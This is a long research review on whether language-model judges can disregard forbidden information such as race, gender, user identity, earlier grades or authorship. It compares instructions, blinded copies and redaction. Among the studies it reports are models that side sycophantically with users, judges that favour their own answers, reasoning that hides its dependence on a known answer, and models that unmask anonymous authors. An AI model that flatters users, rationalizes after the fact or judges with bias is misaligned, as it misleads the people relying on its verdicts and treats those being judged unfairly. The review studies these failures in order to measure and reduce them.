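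To test cause and effect, Rana used activation patching, which involves running a model on two prompts and copying activations from one run into the other. When the model had obeyed the ban on a word, copying in late-layer activations from a run without the ban raised that word's probability by up to 0.38, while copying early-layer activations had no effect. So in this model, the late layers determine whether the ban works.

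*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distraction weakens a ban on mentioning a word in nine open-weight models, as it weakens thought suppression in people. The researchers told each model not to mention a word, such as "sheep" in a text about farm animals, then added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text and measured how likely the word was to come next at each length. In eight models, the word was more likely soon after the ban than after the longest distractions, which the researchers interpret as rebound. The ninth, GPT-OSS-20B, showed almost no rebound.

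But Niu and colleagues found that a word becomes more likely just because it appeared earlier, even without a ban. If this effect fades with distance, it would produce the same pattern as the supposed rebound. In all eight models, the rebound fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distraction lengths, which fits the fading effect of an earlier mention at least as well as it fits a failure of the ban. Telling the two explanations apart would require prompts that mention sheep without banning them.

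Mann and colleagues also switched off attention heads one at a time in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. About 15–20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the effect. Heads in the early layers tended to make the forbidden word less likely, while the heads that most strongly made it more likely were in layers 12–17. This evidence is causal, as is that of Niu and colleagues, who found that switching off 3–10% of heads made a model answer much as if the distracting text weren't there. Rana found the decisive layers much nearer the end of the model, so the location may differ between models or depend on the method.

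All these bans concern what a model says, so a judge could obey a ban on mentioning an earlier grade and still let that grade determine the new one. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied a case of this kind by giving a model a question and its answer and asking for the reasoning from one to the other. Developers use such reasoning to train other models, but it is less useful if the model worked backwards from the answer.

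Peng and colleagues measured how much each step depended on seeing the answer. At token $t$ of the reasoning, let $h_t$ be the model's uncertainty about the next token without the answer in its prompt, and $k_t$ its uncertainty with the answer. Over $n$ tokens, the dependence is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(h_t - k_t).$$

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made its reasoning look slightly more independent of the answer, with the overlap in wording falling from 41.9 to 40.2. But the reasoning's dependence on the answer rose from 47.5 to 52.5, and to 52.7 with a more threatening instruction. Both measures are rescaled.

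The researchers suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it, much as Wegner proposed that people keep track of thoughts they are trying to suppress. They did not test this explanation directly. The instruction also asked the model to hide the answer, which is different from disregarding it, so a model that worked backwards from the answer and concealed this was following the instruction. An approach without a ban worked better. When the model first wrote an abstract plan, with steps such as "inference" and "evaluation", and then filled it in, dependence on the answer fell to 33.3, even though the answer stayed in the prompt.

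### Where does an anchor take effect?

An earlier grade can act as an anchor, like the settlement demands that influenced judges' awards. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, looked for the layers where anchoring happens. In some tests, they asked a model to compare a quantity with a given number and then estimate it. For example, they asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. In others, they put an irrelevant statement before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." The models' answers showed clear anchoring on 22–61% of the questions, depending on the model.

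Huang and colleagues applied activation patching to ten of these questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They describe anchoring as shallow because activations on the anchor affected the answer only in layers before the middle of the model. But the anchor may still influence the answer in later layers. Attention heads may already have copied its influence to the tokens where the model forms its answer, in which case changing the activations on the anchor itself would no longer affect the answer.

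A general prompt to think carefully about the question slightly increased the share of anchored questions in both models that received it. Having the model set its own standard before answering reduced the share from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama but left it about the same in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that the layers that carry an anchor's influence differ between model families. They tested two Llama and two Qwen models on 100 multiple-choice questions, and compared each prompt containing an anchor with a version that had a string of Xs in place of the number. In the Llama models the influence ran mostly through the earlier layers, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the Qwen models it ran mostly through the middle and late layers.

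About two thirds of the most important connections between components were the same for high and low anchors, so a single repair inside a model might work whether an earlier grade was too high or too low. But that repair might stop working after further training. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, blocking a low anchor in the most important 5% of connections undid 92% of its effect on the model's preference between the right answer and the anchor. When the connections were instead chosen by their importance in the version trained to follow instructions, blocking the anchor undid only 29%.

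Neither anchoring study told a model to ignore the number, so they trace the number's influence but don't show how an instruction changes it. Researchers could test this by telling a judge model to ignore an earlier grade, removing the grade from its activations, and checking whether the verdict changes. If the removal succeeded and the verdict stayed the same, that would mean the judge had represented the grade without using it.

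## How does consulting a blinded copy compare with an instruction?

Researchers can also test an instruction without looking inside a model, by comparing the model's verdicts under the instruction with its blinded verdicts. Christian and Mazor did this with GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then let the model send an edited version of the case to a fresh copy of itself and read the copy's answer. The copy had never seen the forbidden information, and a human judge has no such copy to consult.

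People can only imagine what they would have decided without the information, but they have some ability to do so. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they hadn't seen it. The pretenders needed about as many guesses as genuine players, and other people couldn't tell the two apart. But playing like a typical person who doesn't know the solution is probably easier than working out the exact verdict one would have given in a particular case.

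### Race and gender

Christian and Mazor's first experiment used yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, that Tamkin and colleagues had written with a language model. Christian and Mazor found that the model had described people differently depending on their race and gender. In one scenario, it called a 60-year-old who wanted to join the military "elderly" if she was white and "young" if she was Black. Only 161 of 1,890 sets of prompts were identical apart from race, so some of the differences that Tamkin and colleagues measured may have come from the wording.

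Christian and Mazor dropped five faulty scenarios and turned the other 65 into templates in which only the race, the gender and the matching grammar changed. Combining two genders with four races gave 520 versions. Another 65 versions used "they" and mentioned neither race nor gender, and the verdicts on these served as the blinded verdicts.

The researchers measured each verdict in logits. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" is

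$$r = \ln\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{no}}}.$$

If $r$ is 0, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If $r$ is 1, "yes" is 2.7 times as likely as "no", and if $r$ is 3.85, "yes" is 47 times as likely. The table gives the average distance from the blinded verdict on this scale.

| Request | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
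| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Rewrite the case without race and gender, then judge the rewrite | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every request moved the verdicts further from the blinded ones, but most of the gaps between groups shrank. The first three instructions reduced the gaps only partly. Both models still favoured Black people under all three, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two. After the rewrite, neither race nor gender had a statistically significant effect on either model's verdicts.

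The model read the full case, and the researchers then inserted a correctly edited version into the same conversation as if the model had written it. They asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to judge only the new text. The edited text wasn't enough to produce the blinded verdict while the original was still in the conversation.

A gap can shrink while the distance grows if an instruction makes "yes" more likely for everyone. All three instructions did this to Qwen, and "ignore" did it to GPT-4.1. But asking the model what it would have decided if it didn't know raised the chance of "yes" most where the blinded answer was "no". The bias also changed direction in some scenarios. GPT-4.1 favoured men for a scholarship by 0.67 logits without an instruction, and women by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided if it didn't know.

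Some of the distance from the blinded verdicts may have nothing to do with race or gender. Christian and Mazor compared all the requests with the same 65 blinded verdicts, so they didn't measure how the added sentences would affect the verdict in a case with nothing to ignore. In the test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a warning made the judge more lenient even without an earlier score. Becoming more lenient after any warning is also a flaw in an evaluator, but it is different from failing to ignore race.

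### How many decisions changed?

A large distance in logits doesn't always mean a different decision. The examples below are invented, and the first two use GPT-4.1's average distance of 9.24.

| Blinded verdict (logits) | New verdict (logits) | Distance | Blinded chance of "yes" | New chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.24 | 9.24 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| −4 | 5.24 | 9.24 | 2% | 99% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 38% | 62% |

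In the first example, the model was already almost certain to say yes, so the shift makes hardly any practical difference. The same shift reverses the decision in the second example, and a much smaller one reverses it in the third. The average distance would be the same for a set of cases like the first as for a set like the second, and Christian and Mazor don't report how many decisions changed.

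Some probably did, since the "if you didn't know" question most affected cases that the blinded model would have refused. But the rise from 3.85 to 9.24 doesn't mean that 2.4 times as many decisions were wrong. The average difference in the probability of "yes" and a count of reversed decisions would be easier to interpret.

The measurements for GPT-4.1 were also less exact than those for Qwen. OpenAI's service gave probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. When both spellings of "yes" or both spellings of "no" were missing from that list, the researchers substituted the probability of the 20th token, which understates how certain the model was. The probabilities also varied between identical calls, so the researchers averaged 50 calls for each verdict.

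### Consulting the copy

To test the alternative, Christian and Mazor gave each model an optional tool that could send any text to a fresh copy of the model and return the copy's answer. The models almost never used it when the case didn't mention race or gender, and they rarely used it without an instruction.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 consulted the copy | Qwen2.5-7B consulted the copy |
|---|---|---|
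| None | 3% | 0% |
| Do not discriminate | 0% | 1% |
| Ignore race and gender | 24% | 30% |
| If you didn't know | 35% | 8% |

The models also made mistakes in editing the cases. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of the cases it sent under "ignore" and 18% under "if you didn't know". Qwen left them in 78% and 65%, and it sometimes stated the race or gender outright. Sometimes a model sent the facts without the question, as if the copy had access to the earlier conversation.

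Multiplying the rates shows that, under "ignore", GPT-4.1 consulted its copy without using gendered pronouns in only about 16% of cases, and Qwen in about 7%. A developer who only offered a model this tool would usually not get a blinded verdict.

The researchers therefore did the editing themselves and tested whether the models would follow a properly blinded copy. They showed each model a conversation in which the copy had answered "yes" and another in which it had answered "no". If $b$ is the copy's own probability of answering "yes", and $f_y$ and $f_n$ are the model's probabilities of "yes" after seeing each answer, the overall probability is

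$$p = b f_y + (1-b)f_n.$$

Both models mostly followed the copy. With each of the three instructions, their verdicts were closer to the blinded verdict than with no instruction, and neither model significantly favoured any group.

A model that always followed its copy would have a distance of zero by definition, so the experiment mainly measured how reliably the model followed its copy. The logit scale also penalizes this method heavily for small departures from the copy. If the copy is 99.99% certain of "yes" and the model follows it 99% of the time, the verdict ends up about 4.6 logits from the blinded one, even though the decision is almost always the same. Consulting the copy still did better than the instructions.

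### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Christian and Mazor treat one form of it as a failure to disregard the user's identity, because a model should judge a dispute the same way whichever party asks.

The researchers wrote 60 disputes, for instance between roommates who disagreed about when to wash the dishes. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts of the same facts, one labelled as the user's side and the other as "their side". They swapped the labels and the order of the accounts, which produced 240 prompts. Since the model always read both accounts, changing the labels gave it no new facts about the dispute.

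Switching the user from one side to the other changed the verdict by an average of 9.34 logits for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen. In an otherwise evenly balanced dispute, a bias of 9.34 logits would give GPT-4.1 a 99% chance of siding with the user. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favoured the other party in a minority of them.

Instructions left Qwen's bias above 11 logits. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced its bias to between 2.5 and 6.6. Telling it not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour turned it against the user, with an average bias of −5.94. In an evenly balanced dispute, that would leave the user with about a 5% chance of winning. A user who asked for an honest opinion might not notice the bias.

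Models seem to be influenced more by whether an opinion is the user's own than by the user's claimed expertise. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that users' opinions swayed models, but stating the user's level of expertise made little difference. Opinions stated in the first person had more influence than the same opinions attributed to someone else.

Christian and Mazor blinded the disputes by replacing the labels with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". The models again made poor use of the blinded copy when they chose how to use it themselves. Qwen almost never consulted its copy, and GPT-4.1 did so in roughly 20–70% of cases but often sent too little information. When the researchers supplied the copy's verdict on a properly edited case, both models became much less biased than with any instruction alone, though they still significantly favoured the user.

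### Is the bias intentional?

GPT-4.1 followed 83% of the copy's verdicts when they favoured the user and 76% when they didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because the models sided with the user even after seeing what they would have said without knowing who the user was. They report the same tendency for Qwen, with rates of 94% and 89%, but the overall rate they give is 85%. It should fall between the other two, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

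The rates for GPT-4.1 support a more modest conclusion. The model would overturn 17 of every 100 verdicts in the user's favour and 24 of every 100 against. A wish to please the user can't explain the 17, because those reversals harmed the user. If whatever caused them was equally common in the other direction, it would also account for 17 of the 24, leaving only seven that a wish to please might explain. Some of the disagreements may have been simple mistakes, because the copy answered with a letter and the model had to work out which party it stood for before answering "You" or "Them".

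The difference of seven percentage points can't be due to the user's side being weaker, because both rates come from the same disputes with the labels swapped. One possible explanation is that a model can have the blinded verdict in its prompt without recognising that its own answer is biased. The original labels were also in the prompt and may have influenced the answer as before, with the copy's verdict only partly counteracting them. The models answered in one word, without giving reasons that might show whether they had noticed the conflict.

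A better test would check whether a model favours the unbiased answer internally while giving the biased one. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) describes a way to do this by comparing how strongly the activations of three open-weight models favour each answer, both across layers and as the model writes out its reasoning. Even a model that favoured the unbiased answer until just before it responded might not represent the change as a bias, so "knowing" seems too strong for the evidence so far.

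The record of the consultation is useful whatever the explanation. Anyone can read what the model sent, what the copy answered and whether the model followed that answer, whereas judges' ordinary explanations often leave out the cues that influenced them.

### Newer models

Both models in this study are now old, and both had to give their verdicts without writing any reasoning first. Instructions sometimes work better on newer models, as the one-line warning from Brown and colleagues did on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

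No study seems to have repeated the full comparison with a blinded copy on newer models. The closest is Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, who tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked contested questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a remark that the answer was maybe, probably or certainly yes, or the same for no. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they measured sycophancy as

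$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes, when the user suggests yes})}{P(\text{yes, when the user suggests no})}.$$

A score of 0 means the remark had no effect on average, and a score of 1 means the model answered yes ten times as often when the user suggested it.

Telling the models not to be sycophantic was unreliable. The instruction made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more and made Claude Haiku 4.5 more likely to contradict them. Bhalla and Gligorić then gave the models ten worked examples of a longer procedure. The model first notes what the user suggests and how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. It then considers what general knowledge implies and how it would answer without the user's remark, and finally gives its verdict.

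This brought most models close to zero. When users said they were certain, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.02 and Llama 4 Scout 0.06. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, still scored 0.37, so it said yes more than twice as often when the user suggested it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.37, so it said yes less than half as often when the user was certain of yes as when certain of no. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence.

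These results may not contradict Christian and Mazor's finding that models couldn't work out their blinded verdicts within a conversation. $S$ is similar to a group gap, because it compares answers under opposite suggestions and never uses the answer the model would give without one. The rewrite in the same conversation also removed the significant differences between groups, but it nearly doubled GPT-4.1's distance from the blinded verdict. Finding out whether the newer models did better would require comparing their answers with the ones they give to the plain questions.

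It's also unclear which part of the procedure helped. The models that received only the instruction had to answer in a single token, while the others could reason at length and had examples to follow.

A smaller change to the prompt can help too. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that having a model turn a user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The rewording removes the user's stance from the question the model answers, although the original statement stays in the conversation.

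### Showing the evaluator only the edited case

If the aim is a blinded verdict, there is little reason to let an evaluator that has seen the forbidden information make the final decision. That evaluator has to choose to consult the blinded copy, edit the case properly and then follow the copy's answer, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen had trouble with all three steps. A program or a separate model could edit every case and pass only the edited version to the evaluator. Christian and Mazor suggest a version of this, in which a model edits its own conversation and then continues from the edited text.

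In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had already compared these designs on an older model, Llama 2 70B. They asked it 200 factual questions that came with a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." In some tests, the model first rewrote the question without the opinion. The last column of the table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each method recovered.

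| What the model saw when it answered | Correct answers | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Question with the opinion | 62.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an instruction to be unbiased | 71.7% | 46% |
| Its own rewrite and the original | 74.5% | 61% |
| Only its own rewrite | 80.3% | 91% |
| Question that never had an opinion | 82.0% | 100% |

Deleting the original after the rewrite raised accuracy by nearly six percentage points, or about 12 questions. The sample is small, but the comparison isolates the effect of deleting the original, and the model did its own editing. The instruction was also less effective than its overall figure suggests, because some errors cancelled out. With the instruction, the model answered 92% of questions correctly when the user suggested the right answer but only 38% when the user suggested a wrong one. It answered 82% correctly when the user gave no opinion.

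Deleting the original is a problem if the editor removes something the evaluator needs. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off long texts when copying them, and an evaluator that sees only the copy can't tell what is missing. A second evaluator with access to the full case could look for such omissions. It should report them and have the case edited again rather than change the verdict itself, because it has seen the information meant to be disregarded.

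Blinded copies can also reveal bias in a model that has to see the full case. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, point out that a low rating for a female job candidate doesn't prove discrimination, because she may be poorly qualified. They let a grader rerun the prompt on the model it was assessing, without the demographic details, and compare the new answers with the original. Praise alone doesn't show that a model is flattering someone, so they tested for sycophancy in the same way, by removing signs of the user's opinion. When they penalised sycophancy in training, the models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of the training.

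## When does hiding information from an AI evaluator fail?

Blinding works only if the edited case leaves out every trace of the forbidden information and keeps everything the evaluator needs. These aims can conflict, because a passage that reveals who wrote a text may also show how good the text is.

### How developers blind a judge

One way to blind a judge is to build its prompt from a short list of permitted items. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026), a comparison of ways to train coding models, had GPT-4.1 grade 7,161 outputs. For each grade, the judge received only the task, the original file and one candidate file. It had no information about which model wrote the candidate, how that model was trained or whether the file had passed an automatic check. Each grade came from a fresh call, so earlier grades and other candidates could not influence it.

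Blinding takes more work when the judge can open files. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on requests from scientists, the judges inspected the files each agent produced. The researchers replaced folder names with meaningless codes and removed the names of models and companies from the agents' text. They also withheld the cost per token, since prices can identify a company. They acknowledge that these steps don't disguise an agent's writing style.

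The software around a model can also put identifying information back. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of an unsigned text. In an early run, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code quoted the email address of the account's owner, who had written the text. The researchers then ran most of their tests through a plain connection to the models. A developer who checks only the case file could miss such a leak.

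Blinding also depends on when identities are revealed. *SGHA* (2026) used the key linking outputs to methods only after the judges had scored everything. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) goes further by locking each score cryptographically before revealing who wrote the answer, much as one conference collected reviewers' first verdicts before revealing the authors. In its tests, revealing identities barely changed scores on factual questions but changed them significantly on geopolitically sensitive ones.

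In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used judge models to grade other models' descriptions of short animations. To keep redaction separate from judging, a program hid which model had written each description. The judges still received a note on what the animation depicted, as human raters do in the original procedure. An earlier prompt also included the average scores from human studies, but the researchers removed them because they wanted to compare the judges' scores with the human ones.

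### Judges that recognise their own writing

Removing a model's name doesn't always stop a judge from favouring its own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models, all now old, compare unlabelled summaries of news articles. The models disproportionately chose their own. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text better, self-preference rose roughly in proportion.

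That correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The researchers also labelled the summaries and then swapped the labels. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the other author's summary when it carried their name. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2.

Recognition has improved quickly since then. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models wrote a text did about as well as random guessing. A year later, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without a list to choose from. Exact versions are still hard to identify. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. But a judge could favour its own company's models without identifying the version.

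In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to make AI judges fairer by disguising the judges' own writing. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, gave a short reason for each answer, and then judged pairs of answers. Mahbub and Feng focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, because preferring its own answer is clearly a mistake in those cases. Judges made this mistake more often when they identified the wrong answer as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

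A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's reasoning with synonyms. Human raters found the original and edited versions equally good. The table shows how often four of the judges chose the right answer over their own wrong one.

| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
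| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The improvement is real but small, and three of these judges still preferred their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Their ability to recognise their own answers fell by only one to three percentage points. Mistral Small's preference is also hard to explain by recognition, because it correctly identified its own answers only 8% of the time and still usually preferred them when they were wrong. The edit can also turn a judge against its own answer when that answer is right. Over all pairs with one right answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

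Replacing two words with synonyms helps a little, but giving both answers the same style can make self-preference worse. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both were in the judge's own words. The judges then recognised their own answers more often and were more likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong.

Rewriting answers in the same style may not stop a judge from favoring its own. Suppose the question is why a character left home. The judge answered "fear", but the correct answer is "debt". After the rewrite, the main difference between the two answers is the reason they give. Whatever led the judge to answer "fear" will probably lead it to prefer that answer again. The judge can also identify its own answer by picking the one it would give. No edit can prevent this without changing the answer the judge has to assess.

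Some apparent self-preference may therefore have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. The judge would make the same mistake if another model had answered "fear", and hiding the author can't correct a misreading of the story. Zahraei and colleagues found a similar problem with persuasive essays, where the claim that triggered the judge's bias was part of the essay. Mahbub and Feng recommend that models not judge their own answers and that several judges vote, but voting helps only if the judges don't all make the same mistake.

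Style still had a separate effect. When the researchers attached a judge's own reasoning to the competitor's correct answer, the three stronger judges in the main experiment became more likely to choose that answer.

How much hiding a name helps seems to depend on what else the judge can see. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no prose style to recognise. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. With labels, judges raised the scores of sets marked as their own and lowered those marked as another model's, regardless of which model had picked them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by contrast, judges read full medical answers and favoured their own even without names. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about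 8%, so hiding them did almost nothing to prevent it.

Some judges are biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, asked 20 models to choose between unlabelled answers of about equal quality. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for a comparable answer by another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with 42% for a comparable answer. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three did neither. Deducting a fixed amount from a judge's scores for its own answers would therefore make many judges less fair.

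### Inferring who someone is

Human reviewers of anonymous papers sometimes guess the authors, usually from the topic, and language models are trained on far more papers than any reviewer has read. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-72B on papers published after its training data ended, giving it each paper's title and abstract with five possible authors. When all five worked in the same field, the model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. When the other four came from random fields, it did so 69% of the time, so the topic alone rules out many candidates.

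Comparing the model with chance, which is about 20%, is more reliable than comparing it with graduate researchers. Gloire and Mitra emphasise that the model did almost four times as well as the researchers, but the researchers were right in only 11% of their 100 attempts. That is well below chance, so something misled the researchers or went wrong in the test.

Newer models can name a paper's author without a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues collected language-processing papers from October 2026 and left out those that a detector classed as AI-written. Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author for 46% of the rest. In a smaller test with 34 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. In the first two conditions, the model had to name two researchers who work on the problem, rather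 than the paper's author, so the different question may account for some of the increase.

Some of these clues are easy to remove, such as a reviewer's citations of their own work, but others are not. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of published peer reviews that contained such citations and 17% of those that didn't. When another model rewrote texts to disguise their style, the share that Opus 5.5 could attribute fell from about 41% to 15% for private peer reviews, but only from 35% to 31% for papers, presumably because the research itself reveals who wrote them.

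Some people are also much easier to identify than others. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 how familiar it was with each reviewer for the ICML 2020 conference. It correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar and none of those by people it rated as unknown. As with human reviewers, blinding may therefore fail most often for the authors whose names would help them. A judge with internet access might recognise more people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that linked up to 68% of pseudonymous accounts to their correct matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct.

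In all these experiments, researchers asked a model to identify someone. The results don't show that a judge would do so unprompted while grading a paper, or that its grade would change if it did.

There is evidence that such clues affect how models judge job applicants. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 neutral résumés, with details typical of four ethnic groups and two genders in Singapore. The résumés gave no names but listed languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages alone and gender from the hobbies and activities. They also favoured the details associated with Chinese and white men. As with the pymetrics games, the models may simply have valued one hobby over another. Deleting every such detail would remove the clues, but it could also remove a qualification, such as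 a language needed for the job.

### Hiding what the judge needs

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured what judges lose when they can't see the material an answer depends on. They used seven public datasets covering question answering, dialogue, summaries, translation, instruction following, fact-checking and arithmetic. In the main comparisons, the same judge assessed each text twice with the same prompt, once with the source or instructions (informed) and once without them (blind).

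In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain the cost. From the answer alone, a false statement that information is missing looks the same as an honest one. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also received the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a range of $100–300 per square foot.

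A judge can't reliably detect this kind of error without the source. It also needs the source to reliably detect invented details, mistranslations and broken instructions, unless it already has the relevant knowledge. It can still find errors that are visible in the text itself, and the source didn't help with these on average. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5.

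| What the judge assessed | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about documents (three judges) | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| Sentences in news summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Answers to short questions | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Replies in a dialogue | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents | 0.689 | 0.700 |

A better judge didn't make up for the missing documents. The most expensive of the three judges in the first row cost 10–17 times as much as the cheapest, but their scores without the documents were almost the same.

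Missing context can also make a judge too harsh. Without the article, the judge of news summaries flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the correct ones. A judge that can't check a claim may treat it as suspect and mark down good work for accurate details.

These mistakes can spread when a model acts on the judge's feedback. Kumar and colleagues had two small models write texts that had to meet specific requirements, such as a word limit, and then revise them. The first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that saw only the text, the revisions met 70%. The revisions met 87% when the models were told only to revise, and 90% when they were given a correct list of their failures. Feedback from a judge that knew the user's request but not the specific requirements lowered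 the share of requirements met nearly as much as feedback from the judge that saw only the text.

However, more context can also make a judge less accurate. When the judge of short answers had no source, adding the question raised the share of correct answers it wrongly flagged from 20% to 54%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer and mark down anything different. In the news task, adding a good human-written summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, as the judge began to flag correct sentences that the summary didn't cover. A reference answer did help with short questions that had only one right answer.

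A redactor may not need to pass on the whole source. In one test, a judge that received only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as one that received everything, with slightly more false alarms. A shorter extract also has fewer places where forbidden information could remain. But it helps only if the useful information can be separated from the forbidden information. In the anonymised earnings calls that Wu and colleagues studied, it could not, because whether a layoff was good or bad news depended partly on the company's identity.

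### When the hidden trait changes what the evidence means

Hiding a trait such as ethnicity can also remove context the evaluator needs. Suppose an employer wants applicants with a skill level of at least 70. A test measures this skill accurately in group A. Everyone in group B takes the test in a second language, which lowers their scores by 10 points.

| Applicant | Test score | Actual skill | Qualified |
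|---|---|---|---|
| First in group A | 75 | 75 | Yes |
| Second in group A | 65 | 65 | No |
| First in group B | 65 | 75 | Yes |
| Second in group B | 55 | 65 | No |

A blinded evaluator can't distinguish the two applicants who scored 65, so it will misjudge one of them wherever it sets the pass mark. An evaluator given each applicant's group can use a pass mark of 70 for group A and 60 for group B, and judge all four correctly. This argument is known as fairness through awareness, after a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

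In this example, the fairer evaluator looks worse on both the group gap and the distance from the blinded verdict. Only a comparison with the applicants' actual skill shows the improvement.

In a French experiment by Luc Behaghel and colleagues, published in 2015, firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview minority candidates than firms that received résumés with names. One explanation is that recruiters who knew a candidate's background made allowances for weaknesses such as a gap in employment. Another is that the firms had volunteered for the experiment, so those inclined to discriminate may have stayed out.

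The argument depends on the evaluator knowing how much the test understates group B's skill and using group membership only to correct for that. A judge model that learns an applicant's ethnicity may do neither. The correction is crude, since a member of group B who is fluent in the language of the test would get 10 points too many. American law also forbids employers from setting different pass marks on employment tests by race, sex or national origin.

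It would often be better to hide the group and tell the evaluator the reason for the difference, in this case that the applicant took the test in a second language. That reason applies to any applicant who did so, including those in group A. But it could also reveal an applicant's ethnicity, as the languages did in the Singapore résumés.

### Testing for leakage

An organisation can check for leakage by asking a separate model to guess the hidden information from the redacted cases, then comparing its accuracy with chance. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit et al., 2026) did this with German résumés. The researchers had language models write résumés from 30 anonymous applicant profiles, pairing each profile with 40 names in turn. The names were split evenly between male and female, and between German and Turkish. Since only the name changed, any consistent difference between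 the men's and women's résumés came from the model that wrote them.

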